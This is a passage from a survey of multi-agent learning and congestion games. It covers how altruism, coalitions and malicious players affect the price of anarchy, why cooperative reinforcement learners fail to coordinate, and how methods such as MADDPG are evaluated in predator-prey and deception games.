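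The altruists are indifferent between their two roads here, so better equilibria also exist, but the harm does not depend on this tie. If road 1 cost 1.99, the altruists would strictly prefer it, and the only equilibrium would have an average cost of 1.495. The harm arises because the altruists judge a move by its effect on current traffic and ignore how others will respond. A planner who foresaw the response would keep them on road 2.

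Brown proves how large this harm can be when costs are polynomials of degree p and a share r of the traffic is selfish. Compared with an entirely selfish population, the mixture can raise the total cost by a factor of up to 1 + pr if r is at most 1/2, and up to 1 + p(1 − r) if r is larger. The maximum factor is highest when half the traffic is selfish. For linear costs it is then 1.5, which is more than the factor of 4/3 by which an entirely selfish population can raise the total cost above the optimum.

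The result covers series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. In the worst cases, the two groups have access to different roads. According to Brown, earlier work with Marden showed that altruists never increase total travel time on parallel roads open to everyone. Brown and Marden also found more complex networks where altruists increase it even when everyone can use every road.

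### When everyone is altruistic

The worst equilibrium can also become worse when every player is altruistic. In Chen and colleagues' model, a player minimises (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the total cost. Selfish players have α = 0. Players with α = 1 care only about the total cost, so they form a team if everyone has α = 1. Learning experiments vary a similar weight, often called the self-interest level.

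For atomic congestion games with linear costs, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), a result Chen and colleagues credit to Caragiannis and co-authors. It rises from 2.5 when everyone is selfish (α = 0) to 3 when everyone is fully altruistic (α = 1). Chen and colleagues explain that a selfish player leaves an arrangement whenever it can lower its own cost, while an altruist may stay because the move would hurt others. More arrangements are therefore stable among altruists, including some bad ones.

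Milchtaich, in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, gives an example with three travellers that reaches this bound. One version has three main roads, each with a cost of twice its number of users, and three side roads, each with a cost equal to its number of users. Each traveller can take a short route, made up of one main road and one side road that no other short route uses, or a long route, made up of the other two main roads and a side road from someone else's short route.

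If all three travellers take their short routes, each has a cost of 2 + 1 = 3, and the total is 9. If all three take their long routes, every main road carries two travellers and has a cost of 4, so each traveller's cost is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and the total is 27.

Suppose they all start on the long routes. A selfish traveller who switches to its short route pays 8 instead of 9, and the other two then save even more by switching too. But the first switch raises the others' combined cost by 1, so the total stays at 27. A fully altruistic traveller therefore has no reason to move first, and a team of three can stay at three times the minimum cost.

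This is an example of miscoordination. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes self-interest from uncoordinated decision-making, two main causes of inefficiency in such systems. Altruism removes only self-interest, but it allows better outcomes if the players can coordinate. Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost falls from 2 to 1 as the level of altruism, α, rises from 0 to 1.

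The perverse effect also depends on the type of game. Chen and colleagues prove that in nonatomic games with linear costs, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 + 2α − α²) when every player has altruism α. In atomic games where each player picks a single resource from the same set, they find that the bound for a mixture of altruists and selfish players also improves as the share of altruists grows. With linear costs and a share α of full altruists, this bound is (4 − 2α)/(3 − α). Both linear-cost bounds fall from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

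An increase in the price of anarchy for a whole class of games does not mean that altruism would harm a given group, because different games may be the worst case at different levels of altruism (Milchtaich, 2021). The example with three travellers does show harm within one game, because only altruists can get stuck on the long routes. But Milchtaich also proves that when an equilibrium changes gradually as altruism rises, the players' total payoff can fall only if the equilibrium is unstable. Roughly, an equilibrium is stable if players lose on average when they move one by one to a nearby alternative.

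### Coalitions that raise costs

A coalition minimises the combined cost of its members and ignores everyone else's. In Pigou's example, a coalition of half the travellers lowers both its own cost and the outsiders'. But Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler (2006, summarised by Chen and colleagues) showed that coalitions in network congestion games can also make the total cost at equilibrium higher than if every player acted alone.

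A small change to Brown's three roads shows how this can happen. Suppose road 1 has a cost of 1.5 instead of 2, and the travellers who can use only roads 1 and 2 form a coalition. If they acted separately, they would all take road 2 and everyone's cost would be 1. As a coalition, they can at first lower their total cost by moving some members to road 1. The cost to each member who moves rises by 0.5, but the combined cost to the members left on road 2 falls by more than that, as long as the outsiders do not change roads.

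The outsiders move from road 3 into the space on road 2, which keeps the cost of road 2 at 1. In the only equilibrium, half the coalition is on road 1 and half on road 2. The average cost is 1.25 for coalition members, still 1 for outsiders, and 1.125 overall. The coalition is worse off than if each member had considered only their own cost.

If the coalition could commit to keeping everyone on road 2, its members would again have a travel time of 1. In Pigou's example, the outsiders were already all on the congested road, so none could take the space the team left. Whether self-interested players undo a team's efforts can therefore depend on whether some of them are on other roads and could move into the space the team leaves.

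### Malicious players

A malicious player tries to raise other players' costs and does not care about its own. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) defines the price of malice as the proportional increase in the other players' delay per unit of traffic that turns malicious, when that amount is very small. Moscibroda and co-authors (2006) had used the term for the ratio between the price of anarchy with and without malicious players. They assumed that selfish players are extremely cautious and that each expects to be the target of every attack. Each price of anarchy in their ratio is a worst case, and the two may come from different games, whereas Babaioff and colleagues compare outcomes in the same game.

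A small amount of malicious traffic can do a lot of harm if one route crosses many others. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, ordinary travellers divide evenly among m short routes, and the malicious player takes a long route through all of them. With linear delays, the price of malice is m − 1, so with ten routes, turning 1 per cent of the traffic malicious raises everyone else's delay by about 9 per cent.

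Malice can also help the other travellers, an effect Babaioff and colleagues call the windfall of malice. In their example, all traffic initially uses a shared entry road, one of two middle roads and a shared exit road. With linear delays, each stage takes 0.5, for a total of 1.5. There are also two bypasses, each with a fixed delay of 1. One replaces the entry and middle roads, and the other replaces the middle and exit roads.

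The malicious player uses every road it can slow down, including both middle roads. Some of the other travellers then switch to the bypasses, which takes more traffic off the entry and exit roads than the malicious player adds. If a share ε of the traffic is malicious, the others' delay falls to 1.5 − ε/6. With 9 per cent malicious traffic, it falls by 1 per cent. If delay grows as the d-th power of traffic, the price of malice in this network is −d/9, so the benefit can be much larger on roads where delay rises steeply with traffic.

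The malicious player in this example considers only the immediate harm of its route. A more far-sighted one would avoid pushing the others into a better arrangement. *Fear in Mediation* proves that no mediator can improve on the best Nash equilibrium in these congestion games, so a mediator who recommends routes cannot produce the same benefit without the threat of a malicious player.

### What the worst cases imply for learning agents

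Some of these bounds apply to learners as well as to equilibria. A no-regret learner is one whose long-run average cost is no higher than that of the best single choice it could have stuck to. Chen and colleagues prove that the limit of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) also holds for the average outcome when all players are no-regret learners. This is only an upper limit, and it does not show how often learners end up on the long routes. Three altruistic travellers who start on their short routes, for example, will stay there.

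Other results, including Brown's bounds and Chen and colleagues' bound for players who each choose one resource, concern only equilibria. They are more informative when a game has a single equilibrium, because players who settle at all must then settle on it. In the three-road example, when road 1 costs 1.99, that equilibrium is the bad outcome.

Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, find that games with altruists often have no equilibrium in which every player sticks to one choice, although one always exists when costs are linear. Babaioff and colleagues find a similar problem with malicious players. On two roads whose delay is the square of their traffic, the malicious player wants to use the busier road and the others want to avoid it, so somebody always has a reason to switch.

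Typical losses may also be far below the limits. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, note that studies of real road networks find a price of anarchy close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. They also prove that it can stay higher at every level of traffic, even in a network of three roads.

### The price of anarchy in Markov games

Researchers have extended the price of anarchy to Markov games by comparing the total long-run reward in the worst equilibrium with the best achievable total. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) gives bounds for smooth Markov games, in which each agent has only a limited effect on the others' long-run rewards. It relates these bounds to softmax policy gradient, a common learning method, in potential games, where a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing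 its policy.

*Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) gives a condition that is easier to check because it involves only the rewards at each step. If a game meets the condition with constants λ and μ, every equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best total reward. With λ = μ = 1, the group loses at most half of that reward to self-interest. This ratio has the equilibrium reward in the numerator, so lower values are worse, the reverse of the convention for costs.

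Inefficiency can differ greatly between situations in the same game, so a single price of anarchy for the whole game can be misleading. Parikh, Nigam and colleagues therefore define a separate one for each starting state in *Context-Aware Inefficiency of Self-Interested Agents in UAV Wildfire Fighting*. In their simulation, drones from different regions drop retardant on a wildfire. The social goal is to minimise the total number of burnt trees, but each self-interested drone gives priority to its own region. They found that the inefficiency varied with the state of the fire. Knowing this could help an agency decide when to take over from local operators.

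Parikh and colleagues estimate these values with independent reinforcement learning because the game is too complex for exact computation. Their estimate of the price of anarchy may be too low for two reasons. Self-interested learners may reach a better equilibrium than the worst one, which the definition uses. Drones trained on the shared goal may also fail to coordinate and fall short of the true optimum.

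## Why teammates fail to coordinate: experiments in one-step games

The three altruistic travellers stuck on their long routes had no conflict of interest, but none had a reason to switch first. Researchers study this kind of failure by having learning agents play a one-step game thousands of times. Every agent receives the same reward, there is no opponent, and only what the agents have learned carries over between rounds. With many learning methods, the agents still settle on a joint action that gives a much lower reward than the best one.

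Most of these experiments use Q-learning. An agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward for each of its own actions. After action a earns reward r, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards r, using the rule Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)). The learning rate α is often 0.1. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by trying another. An independent learner does not see its teammate's action, so its estimate for each action combines rewards earned alongside different teammate actions.

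Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, identify five causes of coordination failure: several equally good joint plans, penalties that hide the best plan, exploration by teammates, noisy rewards, and teammates whose policies keep changing.

### Several equally good plans

In a simple coordination game, two agents each choose option 1 or option 2, and earn 10 points if they match and nothing if they don't. With a teammate that chooses at random, both options average 5 points, so neither looks better. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, ran 100 trials of this game and found that independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each option in about half the trials. If one agent happens to choose an option slightly more often, that option earns the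 other agent more points on average, so the other starts to favor it too and the preference grows.

Agents that can see each other's moves may still fail to coordinate for a while. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) gives an example in which two agents score only if both go left or both go right, and each expects the other to make its most frequent past move. If one goes left and the other right, both switch in the next round and fail again. Each has now seen the other go each way once, so they choose at random and have another even chance of matching. Once they match, they keep matching, and on average they lose only two rounds.

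Having equally good plans to choose from rarely causes lasting coordination failure when a mismatch is not penalized. Matignon and colleagues tested five learning methods on a game with two equally good plans and no penalty, and all five found one of the best plans in every one of 500 trials.

### Penalties that hide the best plan

Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Action Anticipation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a game in which two agents each approach one of three landmarks. Treated as a single choice, it has these payoffs for the team:

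| | Left green | Gray | Right green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left green** | 2 | 0 | −20 |
| **Gray** | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Right green** | −20 | 0 | 2 |

Against a teammate that picks uniformly at random, either green landmark averages (2 + 0 − 20)/3 = −6 points, while gray averages 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Both agents therefore learn to choose gray. Neither can then gain by switching alone, although both would earn five times as much if they chose the same green landmark. Against a random teammate, gray has the higher average whenever the mismatch penalty exceeds 1.6 points.

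In relative overgeneralisation, agents prefer a safe action because the better one scores badly when averaged over a teammate's exploratory actions. This can happen without negative payoffs, as in an example from *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016). Two agents get 10 points if both choose *a*, but nothing if only one does. They get 7 if both choose *c*, 5 if both choose *b*, and 6 if one chooses *b* and the other *c*. If a teammate chooses at random, *a* averages 3.3 points and *c* averages 4.3.

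The problem can arise only if each agent has at least three actions. Suppose each has only two, and the payoffs are w for the best joint action, z for the safe one, and u and v for the two mismatches. For the safe action to have the higher average payoff for both agents, u + z must exceed w + v and v + z must exceed w + u. Adding these inequalities gives z > w, which contradicts the assumption that w is the best payoff.

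How sure an agent must be of its teammate before choosing green depends on where else the teammate might go. Let p be the probability that the teammate goes to left green and q the probability that it goes to right green. The average reward is 2p − 20q for going to left green and 0.4(1 − p − q) for going to gray, so left green is better when p > 1/6 + 49q/6. If the teammate might go to gray but never to right green, p only has to exceed 1/6. If it might go to right green but never to gray, p has to exceed 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the other two landmarks are equally likely, p has to exceed about 84 per cent. An agent that knows its teammate prefers green, but not which green, should choose gray.

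Multiplying these payoffs by five gives Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, with the penalty, k, set to −100. They found that larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach one of the best plans. But Matignon and colleagues got ordinary Q-learners to reach one in 97 per cent of trials with k = −100, by carefully choosing how fast exploration declined. Their agents chose less randomly as a "temperature" fell from 5,000, and the 97 per cent came from multiplying it by 0.997 each round. With a multiplier of 0.9, exploration ended within about 80 rounds and no trial succeeded. With 0.998, the agents were still exploring when the 3,000 rounds ran out, and success fell to 73 per cent.

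Claus and Boutilier's climbing game is harder:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents begin by choosing action c, because it has the best average score against a random teammate, and they score 5 points. Agent 1 then discovers that b scores 6 as long as its teammate stays at c. Agent 2 switches to b too, and they score 7. They stop there because they can reach 11 only by switching to a together, and they lose 30 points if only one of them switches. Even with tuned exploration, ordinary Q-learners found the best plan in only 16 per cent of Matignon and colleagues' trials.

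Claus and Boutilier prove that, under suitable conditions, such learners almost surely reach a Nash equilibrium, but in the climbing game this can be the one worth 7 points.

### Exploring and changing teammates

In the landmark game, an agent that has settled on left green but picks at random in a tenth of rounds still goes there 93 per cent of the time, often enough to make left green the best reply on average. But if its teammate learns at a rate of 0.1, a single mismatch can lower the teammate's estimate for green from 2 to 2 + 0.1 × (−20 − 2) = −0.2, which may be below its estimate for gray. If the teammate then moves to gray, its partner stops earning anything at green, and the pair may drift back to the safe landmark.

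Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 10 per cent, this is 19 per cent for two agents and 65 per cent for ten. Wei and Luke describe a run of the climbing game with noisy rewards. Both agents had learned to prefer action a by about round 2,000, but continued exploration then lowered their estimates for a, and around round 2,500 they switched to c.

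An agent should respond differently to a lasting change in a teammate's policy than to an exploratory move. If Agent 1 switches permanently from c to b in the climbing game, Agent 2 should follow, but if Agent 1 is only exploring, Agent 2 should stay where it is. An independent learner observes only its own reward, so it cannot immediately distinguish the two cases.

A bad reward can also result from noise. In the partly noisy climbing game, the payoff of 7 becomes either of two equally likely values with the same average. If these are 14 and 0, an agent that remembers only its best result will value b at 14 and prefer it to the action that reliably gives 11. In the fully noisy version, every payoff is random. Averaging over many rounds deals with noise but brings back the bias against actions that need a matching choice.

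### Giving bad outcomes less weight

The simplest remedy is to ignore bad outcomes. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent in a one-step game raises its estimate for an action to the highest reward the action has earned and never lowers it. The agent changes its preferred action only when it finds a better one, so teammates keep the first best plan they discover, even if several plans are equally good. This method provably finds the best policy in team games without noise.

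Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It uses the normal learning rate α when a reward exceeds the current estimate and a smaller rate β when the reward is lower, so the estimate settles roughly where the upward and downward adjustments balance. In the landmark game with a random teammate and β = α/10, the estimate for green settles near 0, where the upward pull of 10 × (2 − 0) equals the downward pull of 20. That is much higher than −6 but still below gray's estimate of 0.33. Green's estimate exceeds gray's only if β is less than α/12.5. With β = α/100, green settles at about 1.76 and gray at 0.39.

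The same bias is harmful when bad outcomes have nothing to do with a teammate's exploration. Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 or −20 with equal probability, whatever the teammate does. Its average reward is −9, but with β at α/100 the agent's estimate settles at about 1.78, so the agent would keep choosing it over a guaranteed 0.4.

Lenient learning ignores many bad outcomes at first and gradually takes more of them into account. Wei and Luke's version, LMRL2, gives each action its own temperature T, starting at 50. Each round has four steps:

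1. The agent chooses an action, more randomly when its actions' average temperature is high. Once the average falls below 2, it stops exploring and always picks the action with the highest estimate.
2. If the reward is at least as high as the current estimate, the agent updates the estimate as in ordinary Q-learning.
3. If the reward is lower, the agent makes this update only with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where θ controls how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, this probability is 2 per cent at a temperature of 50 and 39 per cent at a temperature of 2.
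4. The agent multiplies the chosen action's temperature by 0.995.

Another approach, the frequency method, records how often an action earns its highest reward. The version Matignon and colleagues call recursive FMQ rates an action at F × (highest reward) + (1 − F) × (average reward), where F is the estimated frequency. If teammates settle on an action that earns 14 or 0 with equal probability, its rating is about 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5. An action that reliably earns 11 is rated at 11, so the agents can still prefer it.

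Wei and Luke tuned several methods to each climbing game, then compared them in 10,000 runs of each game. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at the best joint action. FMQ is the original frequency method, and SOoN is a later extension for games with many states.

| Method | No noise | Partly noisy | Fully noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 28 | 39 |
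| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 75 | 26 |
| FMQ | 100 | 99 | 39 |
| SOoN | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| LMRL2 (lenient) | 100 | 99 | 90 |

Ordinary Q-learning averages out noise, so noise hardly affects it, but it rarely finds the best plan in any version of the game. The optimistic methods solve the noise-free game but lose much of their advantage when many of the good and bad rewards are due to chance. Matignon and colleagues saw an even sharper drop for hysteretic learning, from 100 per cent without noise to 82 per cent with partial noise and 0 with full noise. Recursive FMQ fell to 58 per cent with full noise.

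Lenient learning did best under full noise, but it benefited from being tuned to the noise level. Wei and Luke set θ to 10 million without noise, 1,000 with partial noise and 10 with full noise. A learner's chance of accepting a bad reward for an action therefore reached 63 per cent after roughly 4,000, 2,200 and 1,200 uses of that action respectively. A team that did not know how noisy its rewards were would have to find a suitable setting by trial and error.

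In larger teams, agents find it harder to tell noise in the rewards from the effects of their teammates' exploration. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to up to five agents and made the reward for the inferior plan noisy. Ordinary Q-learning found a best plan in 98 per cent of trials with three agents but only 6 per cent with four. Recursive FMQ still succeeded in 92 per cent of trials with four agents and 94 per cent with five.

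### Searching for good joint actions

Agents that can see one another's actions can estimate the reward of each joint action separately, so a −20 for choosing different greens doesn't lower the estimate for choosing the same green. But Claus and Boutilier found that this information alone helped only slightly. Their joint-action learners still rated each of their own actions by its average estimated reward given the teammate's past behaviour, which is nearly what an independent learner does.

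They then tried rating each action by its best possible result. This worked poorly in the penalty game because the two best plans had equally good results, so the agents could not choose between them. Weighting the best result by the probability that the teammate would make the matching choice led the agents to a best plan every time in preliminary tests. Using a mixture of the best and average results also led them to a best plan every time, and they earned more reward during learning.

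A team can avoid most of this difficulty if its members agree on how to search. In *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003) give the agents a common numbering of the joint actions and the same deterministic learning algorithm. Since all agents receive the same rewards, they always choose the same joint action to try next, and each carries out its own part without needing to observe the others. In the noise-free climbing game, such a team could try each of the nine joint actions once and then repeat the one that gave a reward of 11.

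Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that teams can reach nearly the best long-run reward in polynomial time, even in games with many states. If the agents lack a common order, they can try random orders until their choices coincide, then keep the order that earned the most. The guarantee requires every agent to use the same algorithm and to know that their interests are identical.

Trying every joint action soon becomes impractical, since five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Many recent methods instead train a neural network to estimate the joint value from each agent's own action values. In QMIX, a widely used example, raising one agent's value can never lower the joint value, so each agent can choose its best action without consulting the others. But this restriction prevents the network from representing the value of an action that is best if a teammate matches it and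 worst otherwise.

*Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called POW, which trains three networks together. An unrestricted network estimates the value of every joint action, a restricted network such as QMIX selects the agents' actions, and a recognition network identifies joint actions that might be better than the current choice. The recognition network cannot rate any joint action above the current choice, so a better one gets the same rating. POW therefore adds every joint action that ties or nearly ties with the current choice to a set of candidates. It trains the action-selecting network only on these candidates and then repeats the process.

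Huang and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two agents earn 8 if both choose A and 7.9 if both choose C, but lose 12 if only one chooses A. When both agents currently choose C, the recognition network rates A–A about as highly as C–C, so both become candidates, while the mismatches do not. Training on the candidates alone lets the agents learn that A–A earns more. POW found A–A, while QMIX settled on C–C, which earns only 0.1 less. A simpler weighting method, CW-QMIX, also found A–A, but its optimistic variant, OW-QMIX, did not.

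The difference was much larger in a predator-prey task where uncoordinated capture attempts lose points. With a penalty of 5, QMIX with POW scored 40 points, compared with 8 for CW-QMIX and 0 for QMIX alone. POW took about 15 to 20 per cent longer to train.

POW estimates the value of a joint action with an unrestricted network that learns from all outcomes, whereas hysteretic and lenient learning discard bad rewards. A joint action that often gives bad rewards should therefore keep a low estimated value. This should help when rewards are noisy, but the rewards in the matrix experiment had no noise. POW also needs centralised training, and Huang and colleagues tested it only on teams with a shared reward.

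### What a self-interested outsider adds

Suppose a third player joins the landmark game and chooses one of the green landmarks each round. If the teammates meet at that landmark, the third player takes their 2 points. The other payoffs stay the same. A team that always meets at left green earns 2 per round until the third player learns its habit and nothing after that, so it would have done better at gray.

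The teammates can use a shared random signal that the outsider cannot see to choose the same green, which earns them an average of 1 point. If they each toss a coin instead, they choose different greens half the time and average (1 − 20)/2 = −9.5 points.

Without a shared signal, the team can guarantee itself at most the 0.4 points from gray. Let x₁ and x₂ be the teammates' probabilities of choosing left green, and y₁ and y₂ their probabilities of choosing right green. An outsider that knows these probabilities blocks the green where they meet more often, so the team earns an expected 2 × min(x₁x₂, y₁y₂) points from meeting at the other. This is never more than x₁y₂ + y₁x₂, the probability that they choose different greens. Each such mismatch loses the team 20 points, so any attempt to use both greens loses more than it gains on average. Gray can therefore be the safest policy when an outsider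 is present, although choosing it is a coordination failure when the team is alone.

The outsider also changes the payoffs while the team is learning. Suppose the teammates estimate left green at 2 and gray at 0.4, and the outsider begins to block left green every round. An ordinary Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 takes 16 rounds to lower its estimate for left green below 0.4. A hysteretic learner that lowers estimates at a rate of 0.01 takes 161 rounds, and a distributed Q-learner never lowers its estimate. Ignoring bad outcomes keeps teammates from being misled by each other's exploration, but it also delays their response to an opponent that is really taking their reward.

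Boutilier proposed that teammates stop learning once they have settled on a convention, which saves computation and prevents a run of bad luck from disrupting a good plan. But if an outsider is still learning, this would leave the teammates as exploitable as the team with fixed policies in the physical deception game.

An outsider that always takes the same action can sometimes make coordination easier. Agents that rate each action by its best possible result cannot choose between two green landmarks that both give a reward of 2. If the outsider always occupies right green, the agents can get 2 only at left green, so both choose it. This would not help ordinary Q-learners, because left green would still average −6 against a random teammate.

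## Experiments in predator-prey and deception games with centralised training and shared signals

Coordination failures are harder to spot in predator-prey and physical deception than in the landmark and climbing games, because there is no payoff table showing how much a team could earn. An episode lasts many steps, the best achievable reward is hard to calculate, and in most experiments the opponent learns too. Researchers therefore compare learning methods with one another, and the results depend heavily on which opponent each team faces.

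### One critic per agent

The best-known method for these games is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues proposed in 2017. It extends DDPG, a single-agent method whose policy gives one definite action for each observation instead of a set of probabilities. Training repeats five steps:

1. Each agent chooses an action from its own observation and adds some random noise in order to explore.
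2. The program records what all the agents observed, did and earned, and what they observed next. It keeps the last million records.
3. For each agent i, the program draws a random batch of records and calculates a target yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′) for each. This is the agent's reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, assuming that all agents then follow their policies.
4. The program adjusts agent i's critic so that its estimate Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) moves closer to the target.
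5. The program calculates how this estimate would change if agent i's action changed slightly while the others' recorded actions stayed the same. It then adjusts agent i's policy in the direction that raises the estimate.

The critic Qᵢ′ and the policies that choose the next actions in step 3 are copies that move only 1 per cent of the way towards the current versions at each update. This keeps the target from changing abruptly as the critic learns.

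The critic takes every agent's action as input, but step 5 changes only one agent's action at a time, so a pair that has settled on the gray landmark can still get stuck there. Methods that anticipate a teammate's next update are meant to remove this limitation.

### The 2017 results

Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with agents that learned independently. In one purely cooperative game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target and a listener must reach it. After 25,000 episodes, MADDPG listeners reached the target 84 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for independent DDPG and between 14 and 25 per cent for four other independent methods. The independent listeners ignored the messages and moved to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the speakers received inconsistent feedback, because a correct message still earned a penalty whenever the listener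 went the wrong way.

The table shows how often each side came close to the target in physical deception, with as many teammates as landmarks.

| Team | Opponent | Two landmarks: team | Two landmarks: opponent | Four landmarks: team | Four landmarks: opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 81.5% | 28.3% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% | 32.1% |
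| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 18.4% | 35.8% |

Against either type of opponent, MADDPG teams reached the target more often than DDPG teams and let the opponent reach it less often. Lowe and colleagues illustrate an example in which one DDPG agent headed straight for the target with the opponent behind it, while its teammate wandered off.

Lowe and colleagues describe the 94 per cent figure as how often the team covered all the landmarks, but in their table it is how often the team came close to the target. One member could do that alone, so the figure does not measure deception directly. The opponent's success rate is more informative but also flawed, because an opponent that cannot tell two landmarks apart loses nothing on average by stopping halfway between them, and it would then have a success rate of zero. Its average distance from the target would be a better measure.

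The predator-prey results are less clear. With prey 30 per cent faster than the predators, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, compared with 9.4 times for DDPG predators. Against MADDPG prey, MADDPG predators made 11.0 touches and DDPG predators 10.3. Lowe and colleagues emphasise the contrast between MADDPG predators chasing DDPG prey (16.1) and DDPG predators chasing MADDPG prey (10.3), but this comparison changes the learning method of both predators and prey. With prey twice as fast as the predators, MADDPG predators did better than DDPG predators against DDPG prey (0.405 touches compared with 0.321) but worse against MADDPG prey (0.202 compared with 0.298). These averages come from only three training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

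Lowe and colleagues also report the results as scores between 0 and 1, which makes different games easier to plot together but hides the size of the differences. If each game's lowest score is set to 0 and its highest to 1, a gap of 0.2 touches with the faster prey looks as large as a gap of 6.7 touches with the slower prey.

### Scoring a team against a learning opponent

When both sides learn, a team's score can fall because the team got worse or because its opponent got better. Suppose predators catch the prey 10 times per episode early in training and 8 times at the end. If the final predators would catch the early prey 15 times, and the early predators would catch the final prey only 4 times, the predators have improved a great deal even though the training curve shows a decline.

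*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2020) introduces an evolutionary method called MERL and compares it with MADDPG. MERL keeps a population of ten teams, favours those with the highest team reward, and produces new teams through random changes. It also regularly adds a team whose members have learned from individual rewards, such as their distance from the prey. In physical deception, every team started with a high score because the opponent had not yet learned where to go. As the opponent learned, the scores of MADDPG teams fell, while those of MERL teams stayed high.

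MERL also scored higher than MADDPG in predator-prey, where the scores rose and fell as the prey adapted. But the prey learned alongside each team, so the two methods faced different opponents. The curves show that MERL did better against its own prey than MADDPG did against its own, but they do not show how the finished teams would compare against the same prey.

The method used to train the prey can affect the predators' score far more than the method used to train the predators. In *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019) tested a game with two predators and two prey. MADDPG predators scored 3.1 against MADDPG prey and 132.3, about 43 times as much, against prey trained with COMA, another method with a central critic. Adding the paper's coordination method to the predators raised the two scores by only 8 and 5 per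 cent.

One solution is to test every team against the same fixed opponent. This makes scores comparable, but a team can learn that opponent's weaknesses instead of a generally good strategy. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained a runner, then froze its policy and trained pairs of chasers to catch it. Chasers trained with independent PPO, a common policy-gradient method, did well against this runner but much worse against one they had not met. Their method, SRPO, simulates partners that depart from their usual behaviour in harmful ways. Chasers trained with SRPO scored slightly lower in training, but their scores dropped much less against the new runner.

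In cross-play, experimenters play each trained team against several trained opponents and compare teams that faced the same ones, so the comparison doesn't rely on a single opponent. Even then, there may be no single best team. In the game with very fast prey, whether the MADDPG or the DDPG predators did better depended on which prey they chased.

### When independent learners do as well

*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) compared two independent methods, DQN and PPO, with several methods that use centralised training, using default settings and five training runs for each. In predator-prey, MADDPG predators scored only slightly higher than DQN predators. Predators trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic, scored much higher, though their results rose and fell as they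 and the prey took turns improving.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the MAPPO predators had learned to cooperate. That is plausible, but MAPPO also trained the prey, and unusually weak prey could have produced similar curves. The researchers used a stronger test for the video game Pong, playing the trained agents against one another and swapping their positions. Independent DQN came second, ahead of MADDPG and MAPPO. Each Pong player can see the whole game and mostly needs to follow the ball, so information about the other player's actions may add little.

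Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each method a better chance to do well by trying 50 settings for every combination of method and task, then training the best one ten more times. In one task, two predators chased a prey that followed a fixed rule. MADDPG averaged 834 points and independent DDPG 727, with standard errors of 80 and 87, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across the four tasks, MADDPG almost never did significantly better than DDPG.

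A central critic can reinforce a good joint action only after the agents have tried it. Roy and colleagues argue that this explains their results, since their agents earned points only for outcomes such as reaching a landmark, not for moving closer. Lowe and colleagues found that MADDPG clearly beat independent DDPG in their deception game, but a central critic does not reliably improve coordination in other games or with other rewards.

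### Giving teammates a shared signal

Theory shows that teammates can do better against an opponent if they base their random choices on a shared signal that the opponent cannot see. Chen and colleagues apply this in a method called Signal Instructed Coordination (SIC). At the start of each episode, all teammates receive the same list of random numbers, typically 20. The list contains no information about the game, so agents could ignore it. To prevent this, SIC trains an extra network to predict the signal from the situation and the teammates' actions, and penalises the team when the prediction is wrong. The teammates can reduce this penalty by letting the signal influence their actions.

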